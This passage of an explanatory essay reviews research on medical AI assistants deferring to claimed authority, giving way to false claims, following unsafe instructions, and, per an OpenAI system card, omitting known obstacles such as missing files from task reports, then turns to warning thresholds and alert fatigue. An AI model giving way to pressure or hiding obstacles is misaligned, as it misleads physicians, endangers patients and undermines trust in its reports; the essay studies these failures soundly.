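Correct advice from a medical student made Claude less accurate than no advice at all, and lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. Apparently, attributing an answer to a low-ranking person can make a model less likely to accept it. A hospital assistant that reads notes from the whole team could therefore discount a student's note even when the student is the only one who has spotted the problem, much as a human supervisor might.

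Deferring to the specialist raised Claude's score by 8.8 points when the specialist was right and lowered it by 5.9 when the specialist was wrong, so on these figures deference helps overall if the specialist is right more than about 40% of the time. Real specialists presumably are right more often than that. But their mistakes are probably more tempting than the average wrong option on an exam, which would make deference more harmful than the experiment suggests.

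A claimed track record also influenced Claude more than rank did. When told that the physician had been right in all nine previous cases and that it had been wrong in all nine, Claude switched its answer 16.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% when given no history. It corrected 69.5% of its wrong answers but gave up 11.1% of its correct ones. The nine cases were invented, so nobody could check them.

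A physician who has made a mistake usually has reasons for it, and those reasons can be much more persuasive than the physician's title. Zhu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o. They told the model that a wrong answer to a case was correct and had it write a justification. In a new conversation, GPT-4o answered the case and a user then disagreed, adding that justification in some trials and claiming authority in others. When GPT-4o's answer was wrong, the user offered the correct answer, and a sound explanation replaced the false justification. The table gives the share of answers that changed.

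| What the user added | Correct answers GPT-4o gave up | Wrong answers GPT-4o corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% | 19.6% |
| Authority | 3.8% | 28.3% |
| An explanation | 31.2% | 93.5% |
| Authority and an explanation | 38.7% | 97.8% |

GPT-4o was right to respond more to reasons than to rank, but it accepted nearly a third of the false arguments. It might accept fewer false arguments written by people, because it wrote these itself and may have found them unusually persuasive. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and newer models may be better at finding the flaws.

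GPT-4o's stated confidence was little help in spotting answers it had changed for a bad reason. In a related test where the specialist gave no explanation, its confidence averaged 89.9 out of 100 when its final answer was wrong and 90.8 when it was right. A designer could not rely on a threshold between those averages to catch the errors.

### Pushback after the model has answered

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment on rank, the model saw the clinician's answer before giving its own. An assistant that objects to an order, by contrast, has already taken a position when the physician pushes back. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) compared the two situations across 1.2 million trials, using five open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and 500 consumer-health questions, each paired with a physician-vetted false claim. The user claimed to be a physician, nurse,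 medical student or layperson, and sometimes cited invented evidence.

The models endorsed the false claim in 2.53% of trials when the first question included it, and in 6.99% when the user raised it as a challenge to a correct answer. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the second excludes trials in which the first answer was wrong. Still, four of the five models gave way more often when challenged, so testing only with opening questions may make a model look safer than it is.

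Models gave way to 9.01% of challenges from physicians, 8.15% from medical students, 5.77% from nurses and 5.05% from laypeople. After adjusting for differences between questions and between models, the odds of giving way to a physician were 2.62 times the odds of giving way to a layperson. For medical students the ratio was 2.19, and for nurses it was only 1.23. The odds ratios look larger than the differences in the rates because of this adjustment.

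These models deferred to medical students nearly as much as to physicians, and clearly more than to nurses, who may have decades of experience, so they were evidently not following a hospital's order of rank. Perhaps they respond more to a connection with doctoring than to seniority, though the experiment doesn't establish why.

When users cited several fake sources in an opening question, the rate of false agreement rose from 1.99% to 3.08%, but when they cited them in a later challenge, it fell from 8.69% to 5.67%. The models that wrote out their reasoning spent more of it on the user's evidence when it came after their first answer, so they may have been more likely to notice that the sources were fake.

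This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, who found that false reasoning made GPT-4o much more likely to give way after it had answered. But the two studies used different models and different kinds of support. Ping's users cited fake articles or guidelines from a nonexistent organisation, whereas Zhu's users gave a clinical argument. A model may find it easier to reject an unfamiliar guideline than a plausible argument, because rejecting the argument requires finding the mistake in it.

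False agreement depended more on the question than on the choice of model. After a challenge, the odds of false agreement were about 16 times the average for a question one standard deviation more prone to it than average, and 5.6 times the average for a model one standard deviation more prone to it. Across all trials, the rate of false agreement was highest for questions about how common a disease is and who is at risk, at 16.6%, compared with 3.3% for questions about treatment. A hospital would therefore learn little from a model's overall score if the hospital's questions differ from those in the test.

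Researchers disagree sharply about how much rank adds to repeated pressure. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 800 medical questions, with three rounds of escalating challenges. By the third round, GPT-4o had abandoned 96.2% of its correct answers when challenged by a simulated chief of medicine, compared with 16.2% when the user only asked it to check again. But when Zhu and colleagues repeated the same sentence to GPT-4o for ten rounds, it changed a correct answer in only 8.3% of conversations with a self-described attending or chief physician, compared with 22.7% when the user disagreed without claiming a rank.

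Differences between the scripts probably explain much of this. In Xiao's script, the chief of medicine pressed harder in response to the model's previous answer, while the chief in Zhu's only repeated their title and their disagreement. What a senior person says when invoking their rank may therefore matter more than the rank itself.

Xiao and colleagues also found that medical knowledge did not guarantee that a model would keep its correct answers. The model with the highest initial accuracy, 97.9%, kept only 41.5% of its correct answers by the third round. A high exam score is therefore weak evidence that an assistant will maintain its objection to a prescription when talking with the prescriber.

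### Does reasoning help?

*Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps could help them check a claim or make up a reason to accept it. In *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026) added a wrong suggestion to medical exam questions, either on its own or introduced with "I am a Medical Expert". The suggestion alone cut DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy by 4.2 points, and the claim of expertise increased the loss to 19.8. For Mistral Large 3, the loss rose from 7.5 to 19.3 points. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, lost only 0.3 points with the suggestion alone and 1.6 with the claim of expertise.

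Christophe and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make a model more vulnerable to authority. They report that the reasoning versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models did well on ordinary questions but collapsed when the user claimed expertise, and that they often rationalised the user's mistake in their written reasoning. This conclusion calls for caution because the paper's detailed results contradict the reported collapse, listing identical scores for those models with and without the claim of expertise.

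Other experiments don't show that reasoning consistently makes models more or less likely to give way. Xiao and colleagues found the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 much steadier than DeepSeek-V3.2. In Ping and colleagues' follow-up challenges, the two models that gave way least often both used reasoning (GPT-OSS-120B gave way in 0.41% of trials and Qwen3-235B-Thinking in 2.69%), but so did the model that gave way most often, a smaller one trained on DeepSeek-R1's output (14.12%).

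The topic of a model's reasoning may matter more. Ping and colleagues sorted the sentences in 235,765 reasoning traces by topic. After a challenge, models gave way less than 2% of the time when they spent little of their reasoning re-examining their previous answer, and about 77% of the time when they spent more than 40% of it doing so. It is unclear which causes which, since a model already moving towards the user's view may write more about its supposed mistake. A written trace may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

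### Harmful instructions and unreported obstacles

A model can carry out an instruction even when it can identify the instruction as unsafe. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment on this, which a team led by Mount Sinai published in the journal *Communications Medicine* in September 2026. The researchers gave 20 open-weight models instructions that conflicted with patient safety and had them choose among safe and potentially harmful actions. The 601 cases were 501 variations on 50 templates and 100 cases from a database of hospital records. The models produced more than 10 million responses across different wordings and repeated runs.

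The models chose a potentially harmful action 16.6% of the time. Short reminders to verify the request or escalate it when it conflicted with safety reduced this to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. When the researchers ran the same prompt ten times, the type of response stayed the same in 80.4% of the sets. In some of the others, the model switched between safe and harmful choices, so a hospital learns little from getting one safe answer to a dangerous instruction. The cases were multiple-choice, and the researchers say their figures do not estimate the risk in a real hospital.

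Silence is hardest to catch when an assistant carries out a long task by itself and reports back only at the end. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) says that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the system card's highlights, which describe these obstacles as known. This is silence in the strict sense, because the model had found the problem and left it out of its report. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception", although an omission alone does not prove an intention to deceive.

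An assistant may fail to report a problem even when the user is neither senior nor insistent. Suppose a physician asks an assistant to check the day's orders against patients' kidney function, and the assistant cannot open the laboratory results. If it reports that it has finished and found no problems, the physician will reasonably conclude that the orders are safe. Training on approval could encourage such reports, since a rater who sees a tidy summary may not know that the assistant couldn't open a file, but this is a guess. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce such omissions.

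### Remedies within the model

Giving the model a verified reference helps, but how much seems to depend on when and how it appears. Ping and colleagues put the correct answer in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model reads before the conversation starts. When challenged, models gave way 6.30% of the time with the answer there and 7.80% without it. Adjusted for question and model, the odds of giving way were 2.3 times as high without the answer. Even with the correct answer in the prompt, the models sometimes endorsed a false claim.

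Zhu and colleagues had much better results when they added one sentence to the challenge, saying that the current clinical guideline supported the model's original diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up 39.8% of its correct answers when three physicians unanimously disagreed with it, but none when the same message included this sentence. GPT-4o and Qwen3.7-plus improved nearly as much. The sentence may have worked better than a reference at the start of the conversation because it came with the challenge and explicitly confirmed the model's answer. Designers could try retrieving the relevant guideline again whenever a physician disputes the assistant's objection.

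In that experiment, however, the models accepted a claim about a guideline without checking it. A physician who misremembers a guideline could presumably mislead a model in the same way by accident. To prevent this, the software would have to retrieve the guideline's text and let the model compare it with the order.

Reminders take less effort, and the Mount Sinai-led experiment is good evidence that they help on average. However, they removed only about two-fifths of the harmful choices. Xiao and colleagues tried a longer instruction that told models to put evidence ahead of social compliance. With it, the small model Qwen3-4B abandoned 5.1% of its correct answers after three rounds of pressure, down from 19.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share fell only from 98.5% to 92.0%. So reminders may help most with models that are already fairly steady under pressure.

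Where a user's expertise is stated also affects how much a model gives way. When Christophe and colleagues moved the claim of medical expertise from the user's message to the system prompt, the wrong suggestion lowered DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy by 9.2 points instead of 19.8, and Mistral Large 3's by 8.3 instead of 19.3. A hospital could put a user's role in the system prompt, but it can't stop a physician from typing "I'm the consultant here" during an argument.

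Training had the largest effect. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples in which a stronger model kept a correct diagnosis under pressure and explained why. The fine-tuned model kept 99.8% of its correct answers through all three rounds, up from 1.6%. Training it only on good reasoning for the initial answer raised the figure to 6.4%, so the model needed examples of disagreement as well as better medical reasoning.

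### Why a model should sometimes give way

An assistant that never gave way would pass most of these tests but still be a bad colleague. Suppose an assistant and a physician each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the assistant is right in 16% of cases, only the physician is right in another 16%, and in 3% both are wrong but choose different answers. When the two disagree, the assistant is therefore right only 46% of the time. An assistant that was 95% accurate would be right in about 80% of its disagreements with the same physician, which justifies holding its position more often, but not every time.

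Current models can be too stubborn as well as too compliant. GPT-4o kept about four-fifths of its wrong answers when a user offered the correct one without an explanation. When Zhu and colleagues showed it both answers and labelled one as the AI's, it chose its own wrong answer around 70% of the time, whichever came first. Without labels, it corrected itself in 34.8% of cases. A designer might therefore have a second copy of the model compare the two positions without labels showing whose they are. This is easy to try, but the evidence comes from only 92 cases.

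Training a model to be firm can make it more stubborn when it is wrong. When Xiao and colleagues gave their fine-tuned model valid clinical evidence against its wrong answers, it accepted the correction only 59.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% and 98.0% for models trained with two competing methods. But the model that accepted 98.0% of corrections kept only 11.2% of its correct answers under pressure.

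On a combined test, which required a model to accept valid corrections and resist empty pressure, the firm model scored 90.0% and the other two scored 68.4% and 35.7%. But that result depends on the mix of cases, and the firm model started out right on about three-quarters of the questions. A rough calculation from the separate results suggests that the firm model would fall behind if the assistant were wrong in more than about two-thirds of its disputes. This could happen if, for example, most physicians who argue know something the assistant doesn't.

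None of the three models did well at both tasks, but in principle an assistant could. A specialist's disagreement is some evidence that the assistant is wrong, and the assistant should take it into account once. Repeating the disagreement more forcefully adds no information about the patient, so it gives the assistant no further reason to change its assessment. But a new fact about the patient should get full weight, even when it comes from a medical student.

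## Deciding when a concern is worth an interruption

An assistant that maintains its concerns under pressure also needs a way to decide which ones to raise. It has almost nothing to lose by speaking, so its designers have to consider how its warnings burden the physician and how wrong warnings harm patients.

### A threshold for speaking

Take a single drug order. Let *p* be the chance that it is wrong, given everything the assistant has read, and let *a* be the chance that the physician corrects a wrong order after a warning. *H* is the harm that the correction averts. The interruption itself costs *c*, whether or not the order is wrong. If the order is sound, there is a chance *b* that the warning leads the physician to spoil it, and *W* is the resulting harm. The assistant should speak when

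*p* × *a* × *H* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *b* × *W*

The left side is the harm that the warning can be expected to prevent. The right side is the cost of the interruption plus the harm to be expected from a false warning. Solving for *p* gives the threshold above which the assistant should speak:

*p\** = (*c* + *bW*) / (*aH* + *bW*)

In a made-up example, an interruption does 1 unit of harm, a missed error does 100, and spoiling a sound order does 20. Physicians correct 60% of wrong orders after a warning and spoil 10% of sound ones. The assistant should then interrupt when the probability of an error is above (1 + 2) / (60 + 2), or about 5%. It should interrupt even when it is 94% sure an order is fine, because a missed error does so much more harm than an interruption.

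If physicians heed only 20% of correct warnings, the threshold for interrupting rises to 3/22, or about 14%, because an ignored warning takes time without preventing harm. An assistant should therefore raise fewer concerns with people who often ignore them, which is uncomfortable because they may be the ones who most need to hear them.

Valuing a minute of a physician's time at far less than a hundredth of a serious injury, as one might argue for, lowers the threshold less than one might expect. Even with *c* at zero, the threshold would be 2/62, or about 3%, because false warnings can hurt patients too. In the methotrexate example, wrongly switching a cancer patient from daily to weekly tablets could be as harmful as missing the error in an arthritis patient. With *W* at 100, and physicians again heeding 60% of correct warnings, the threshold is about 16%.

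### Rare errors and false warnings

An assistant can judge the great majority of orders correctly and still be wrong in most of its warnings. Suppose 20 of 1,000 orders contain an error. An assistant with 90% *sensitivity* flags 90% of the wrong orders, or 18. With 95% *specificity*, it passes 95% of the 980 sound orders and flags the other 49. The *positive predictive value*, the share of warnings that point to a real error, is 18 out of 67, or 27%.

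| Wrong orders per 1,000 | Specificity | True warnings | False warnings | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 20 | 99% | 18 | about 10 | 65% |
| 1 | 95% | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| 1 | 99% | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |

In the first row, raising sensitivity to 100% would add only two true warnings per 1,000 orders, while raising specificity to 99% would remove 39 false ones. Specificity matters even more when errors are rarer.

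The positive predictive value is also the average of *p* over the orders that the checker flags. With a threshold of 5%, warnings are worthwhile on average in every row except the third, so a checker can be worth having even if nearly three-quarters of its warnings are wrong. If physicians heed only a fifth of correct warnings and the threshold is 14%, warnings in the fourth row are not worthwhile on average either.

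Very high specificity is possible for a narrow task. *Natural Language Processing for Enhanced Clinical Decision Support in Allergy Verification* describes a program that checked hospital prescriptions for drugs to which the patient had a recorded allergy. The 80,917 prescriptions included 103 such errors, about one in 800. The program caught 78 of them and raised only 19 false warnings, 12 of which involved a single drug, hydromorphone. Its specificity was 99.98% and its positive predictive value was 80%. At 99% specificity, it would have raised about 800 false warnings and had a positive predictive value of about 9%.

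Broader reviews are harder, and a study's sample can make them look better than they would be in routine use. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b on finding medication problems in the records of 277 patients in north-west England. According to the clinician who checked its work, it flagged every patient who had a problem and correctly passed 83% of those who didn't. Of the patients it flagged, 94.5% had a problem, but so did about three-quarters of the whole sample, because the researchers had deliberately included many high-risk cases. If only 2% of patients had a problem, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that about 11% of flagged patients had one.

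Many tests of error detection hide the same weakness by using equal numbers of wrong and correct notes. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, gave 15 open-weight models pairs of clinical notes that differed by one sentence, which was wrong in one note and right in the other. The models saw each note separately. Random guessing would get both notes in a pair right 25% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models did worse. They often pointed to the relevant sentence but gave the same verdict on both versions. These models were fairly small and had no task-specific training, so the best current models may do much better. But a test in which half the notes contain errors would still be a poor guide to how many false warnings they would raise in a hospital.

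### From one threshold to several

Besides interrupting or saying nothing, an assistant could put an unobtrusive note beside the order or record the concern for a pharmacist to review that evening. Each response has its own chance of correcting an error (*a*), chance of spoiling a sound order (*b*) and burden (*c*). The best response to an order is the one with the highest net value, *paH* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*bW*. The numbers in the table are also invented, with *H* again at 100 and *W* at 20.

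| Response | *a* | *b* | *c* | Best when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | below 0.5% |
| Record only | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5% to 2.7% |
| Show quietly | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 2.7% to 6% |
| Interrupt | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 | above 6% |

The option of leaving a quiet note raises the threshold for interrupting from 5% to 6%, because an interruption has to be better than a note, not just better than silence. Recording a concern is worthwhile only if somebody reads the record in time to act on it. If nobody does, *a* is zero for that response and the designers might as well remove it. AI Consult, an error checker that clinics in Nairobi have tested, uses traffic-light colours for similar tiers.

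These thresholds apply only to errors of one severity. For a duplicated vitamin prescription, *H* might be 5 and *W* might be 1. With the other numbers unchanged, the assistant should interrupt only if it is at least 47% confident there is an error. If a designer sets one confidence level for all interruptions, the assistant will therefore interrupt too often about vitamins, too rarely about methotrexate, or both.

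Several minor concerns can also share an interruption. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999), Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel weigh the total value of a group of messages against the disruption of one combined alert. They also compare telling the user now with waiting until the user would have looked anyway, so the value of interrupting is only the harm prevented by avoiding that delay. An assistant can wait until the end of a conversation with a patient to flag a wrong tablet order that the pharmacy won't dispense until the afternoon, but it needs to interrupt if a nurse is about to give a wrong injection.

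### When to ask instead of warn

Comparing expected values to choose between silence, a question and action has a long history in medicine and software. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, Pauker and Kassirer described a treatment threshold in 1975, the probability of disease at which a doctor has no preference between treating and not treating. They later split it in two for cases where a further test is available, as *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, orders the test between the two, and treats above the upper one.

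*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how a program can decide whether to act, ask, or do nothing. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the program can take the lead. Horvitz's example, LookOut, read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. In between, it asked the user first. The thresholds depended on how good or bad each outcome would be for the user, which varied with the circumstances. For example, an unwanted appointment is worse for someone deep in another task, so the threshold for acting rises.

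The rule for objections has the same structure, but it needs *a* and *b* because an objection has no effect unless the physician acts on it, whereas LookOut could open the calendar by itself.

An assistant can use a question as its equivalent of the medical test. "Is this for her arthritis or her lymphoma?" takes the physician slightly longer to handle than a warning, because it needs an answer. But a physician who knows about the lymphoma can say so, and is less likely than after a warning to change a correct order. If a question has an *a* of 0.55, a *b* of 0.02 and a *c* of 1.5, and wrongly changing the order would be as harmful as missing an error (*W* = 100), asking is better than either silence or a warning when *p* is between about 6% and 58%. If *W* is only 20, the range is about 3% to 17%. So questions are most useful when the assistant is unsure and a false warning could do real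 damage.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general test. A model estimates how good its decision would be if it acted now, then simulates the possible answers to a question and repeats the estimate for each one. The average improvement is the value of the information, and the model asks only if this exceeds the burden of asking. If every possible answer would lead to the same decision, the question has no value, however uncertain the model is. In simulated tasks that included medical diagnosis and booking flights, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to ask whenever the model's confidence fell below a fixed level, regardless of the stakes.

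Asking also wastes time if the assistant could have found the answer itself. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) limited eight models to one to three optional questions per customer-service task. They measured the burden on the user by counting questions, giving extra weight to any that were hard to read or not worth asking. The limit reduced this burden by 36–73%, and the models kept 86–94% of their task score with unlimited questions. Having the model check each question against a memory of earlier answers reduced the burden by another 13%. The users were simulated. Also, losing up to 14% of the score may be acceptable in a shop but not in a hospital. A hospital should probably start with the memory check and have the assistant search the patient's record before it asks about a diagnosis.

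### Learning when to advise

Developers can train a system on records of when advice helped people, instead of estimating each term in the rule. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) had 1,096 online participants predict whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. Some participants saw an algorithm's prediction every time, after giving their own answer. Others saw it only when a second model estimated that the algorithm was likely to be closer to the truth than they were.

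That second model advised on 37% of predictions. Participants who had its help scored 0.781 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.770 for those who always saw the advice and 0.719 for those who never did. Participants who saw advice at random times scored 0.755, so the benefit came from choosing the right moments, not just from giving less advice.

The modest overall gain hid a trade-off. With selective advice, participants raised false alarms about 23% of the defendants who went on to comply, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they missed 51% of those who went on to break the terms, up from 42%. The researchers had trained the model to advise whenever the algorithm was more accurate, without treating either kind of mistake as worse. A hospital that trained an assistant this way could have fewer interruptions but more missed overdoses.

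The assistant should speak up when its advice is likely to improve the physician's decision. Being unsure that the physician is right, or facing a difficult case, is not enough reason, because the advice may also be bad in difficult cases. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best policy within a limited budget is to show advice where it most reduces the expected error, and never where it increases it. On a task of spotting fraudulent emails, people were about 79% accurate without a machine's prediction and 76% when they always saw it. A policy that estimated the benefit of showing the prediction reached 81%, but a policy based on uncertainty never did better than showing nothing.

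*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used records from 535 programmers to predict which code suggestions they would reject. The system could have hidden a quarter of all suggestions, and the programmers would have rejected 95% of the hidden ones. But when the researchers used acceptance as the reward for choosing which suggestions to show, the suggestions could get worse.

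Relying on acceptance is riskier for objections, because a physician may reject a correct warning. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes an algorithm that advises only if the person is at least 50% likely to accept the advice. Under the threshold rule, an assistant that is 90% sure of a serious error should speak even to a physician who accepts only one warning in five, because it can expect to prevent 18 units of harm while causing about 1.2. The 50% requirement would stop it from speaking. Developers can use acceptance to estimate *a*, but they should not treat it as proof that a warning was right.

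The effect of selective advice may also depend on how expert people believe they are. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made financial decisions with an AI that either always advised or sometimes withheld its advice. Among people who rated their own expertise highly, selective advice raised later acceptance from 38% to 53%. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73% to 68%, which could be chance. The researchers withheld advice at random, so better advice can't explain the rise. If physicians respond like the self-rated experts, an assistant that speaks less often will be more persuasive when it does. But the participants were members of the public, and those who rated their expertise highly were not necessarily specialists.

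### Can a model's confidence supply *p*?

The easiest way to estimate *p* is to ask the model how likely the order is to be wrong. The answer is useful only if the model is *calibrated*, which means that about 10% of the orders it rates as 10% likely to be wrong really are wrong.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. They used the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A model that is 90% sure and wrong scores 0.81 on that question. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random among four options and always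 stating 25%.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had by far the worst score (0.367), although it was one of the company's newest models in the test. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%, so an assistant like it would be little help in telling a 3% risk from a 10% one, as the thresholds above require. The questions covered puzzles, arithmetic and obscure facts, so a hospital would need to test calibration on its own orders. GPT-4o's average confidence, as noted earlier, was almost the same for right and wrong diagnoses, which is another reason to check.

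Calibration isn't sufficient either. If 2% of orders are wrong, a model that rates every order as 2% likely to be wrong is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't be used to find the errors. The model also has to give wrong orders higher probabilities than sound ones, which most of Zhang and Beheshti's models failed to do.

A model's internal activity may indicate its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity that was almost unrelated to their stated confidence. Adjusting the models so that their stated confidence followed this signal made that confidence considerably more reliable. A developer with access to a model's internals could make this adjustment, but a hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't.

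The hospital can run the assistant on past orders, have experts check them, and see how often orders with a given score are wrong. This takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If one order in 1,000 is wrong, experts have to check about 100,000 orders to find 100 errors. The hospital also can't rely on existing records to identify errors. Normand and colleagues found that patients' medication changed within three months after 30.8% of the reviews that had recorded a problem, and after 30.2% of those that had recorded none.

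Even a large set of checked orders won't remove the assistant's blind spots. When GPT-OSS-120b made mistakes in the NHS records, failures to reason about the patient's circumstances outnumbered factual errors by about six to one. One common failure was overconfidence in uncertain situations. An assistant may know the dosing rule for methotrexate and still set *p* far too high because it hasn't considered that the patient might have cancer.

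### What the rule leaves out

The rule does not specify who should choose *H*, *W* and *c*. LookOut let users set their own values, which makes sense when the person who chooses a bad setting is also the one who suffers from it. A physician who sets *c* high saves their own time, but the patient bears the risk. Doctors have had a similar difficulty with treatment thresholds. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) note in *The threshold model revisited* that the original model did not explicitly include the decision maker's values and preferences. According to the tuberculous meningitis article, clinicians and patients also weigh the same risks differently, and there is no agreed method for setting the threshold.

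Sometimes people can agree on what the assistant should do without agreeing on the values they assign to the outcomes. With the checker whose warnings are right 27% of the time, and the original numbers for everything else, interrupting is worthwhile unless the harm from an interruption exceeds about 15 units. A physician who objected on those grounds would have to think that seven interruptions were worse than one serious medication error. If the answer is less clear, the hospital could publish the break-even value and let clinicians and patients debate it.

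Adding up harms also hides who suffers them. A hundred small delays and one patient's death might come to the same total, but few people would call them equal. A hospital might therefore require an interruption for any plausible fatal error, whatever the formula gives. But almost any drug can kill someone, so this rule needs its own minimum for *p* to avoid producing the excess warnings that the threshold was supposed to prevent.

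The rule's most serious omission is the effect of one warning on later ones, since it treats every order separately and holds *a* fixed. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people who happened to receive advice less often were more likely to follow it. If each false warning lowers *a* by 0.001 over the next 1,000 orders, 18 of which contain an error that the assistant will flag, the expected loss is 0.001 × 18 × 100, or 1.8 units. That is nearly twice the loss from the interruption itself. Adding it to the harm from a false warning raises the threshold from about 5% to 7.5%.

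## How frequent warnings lose their effect

People may stop heeding warnings because of *overload*, which means they receive more messages than they have time to sort and so miss the useful ones. They may instead stop because of *desensitization*, in which the same message has less effect each time it appears, even on someone with time to read it. If a hospital thinks overload is the cause, it should remove poor warnings and simplify the work around them. Retiring old warnings or changing how they look is the better response to desensitization. A language model can easily word the same warning differently every time, but that would help only with desensitization.

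### A test in clinic records

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them.

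If overload is the cause, clinicians with more work, more complex work or more uninformative messages should accept fewer warnings. There were over a million messages, too many for the researchers to read to find the uninformative ones, so they counted repeats, which were messages a clinician had already received about the same patient that year. For the typical clinician, repeats made up 26% of reminders and 32% of drug warnings.

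Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. These are relative changes, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more reminder per visit, or 18% with a share of repeats five points higher. Acceptance did not detectably vary with the number of patients or visits a clinician had.

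To test for desensitization, the researchers tracked acceptance of six new reminders month by month. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, the reminder for flu vaccination in older patients, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

The results favour overload, but they don't rule out desensitization, because the clinicians were already receiving thousands of reminders a year and may have become desensitized before the new ones arrived. An earlier study by Embi and Leonard did find that clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The evidence for overload is also weakened because a reminder about a missing vaccination presumably reappears until someone gives the vaccine. Clinicians who ignore reminders would therefore receive more of them, and more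 repeats.

Clinicians who overrode the first drug warning about a patient also overrode 99.9% of the repeats. An assistant should therefore record that a physician has already explained an order, and raise the same concern again only if something has changed, such as the dose or a laboratory result.

### How often clinicians override warnings

Articles on alert fatigue often say that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug warnings. Ancker and colleagues attribute this range to a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, so the range describes systems at least twenty years old. The clinicians in New York were above this range, since they accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings.

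Newer studies show that clinicians still often override drug warnings. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that clinicians at an Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy warnings in 2023. It cites a recent review of similar systems that found override rates from 44% to 97%.

Override rates for other kinds of warning are often lower. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied alerts that recommended blood pressure treatment for patients with kidney disease.

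| Source | Warnings | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| van der Sijs and colleagues | Drug safety, review published in 2006 | 49–96% |
| Ancker and colleagues | Drug interactions and allergies, 2010–2013 | Over 99% |
| Masud and colleagues | Drug allergies, 2023 | 98.9% |
| Al Wahsh and colleagues | Other hospital alerts, 2023 | About 95% for the 11 alerts with the most overrides, 75% for the rest |
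| Samal and colleagues | Blood pressure treatment, 2021–2022 | 59.6%, plus 14.6% postponed |

### Why an override does not prove fatigue

A clinician may override a warning because it is false, repeats an earlier one, comes at the wrong time, or concerns a problem that someone is already dealing with.

Many of the allergy warnings in Alabama were probably false. Only 9.7% of warnings were for the drug recorded as causing the allergy, and the rest were for related drugs. In 70% of warnings, the patient had already received the drug. But clinicians overrode 98.5% of warnings about potentially life-threatening reactions, nearly the same as the 98.9% for milder ones. This suggests they were dismissing warnings out of habit as well as for good reasons.

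The reasons that clinicians entered do not reliably show whether they had considered the warnings. The most common, at 42.8%, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", but physicians told Masud and colleagues that they often expected these warnings and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default option.

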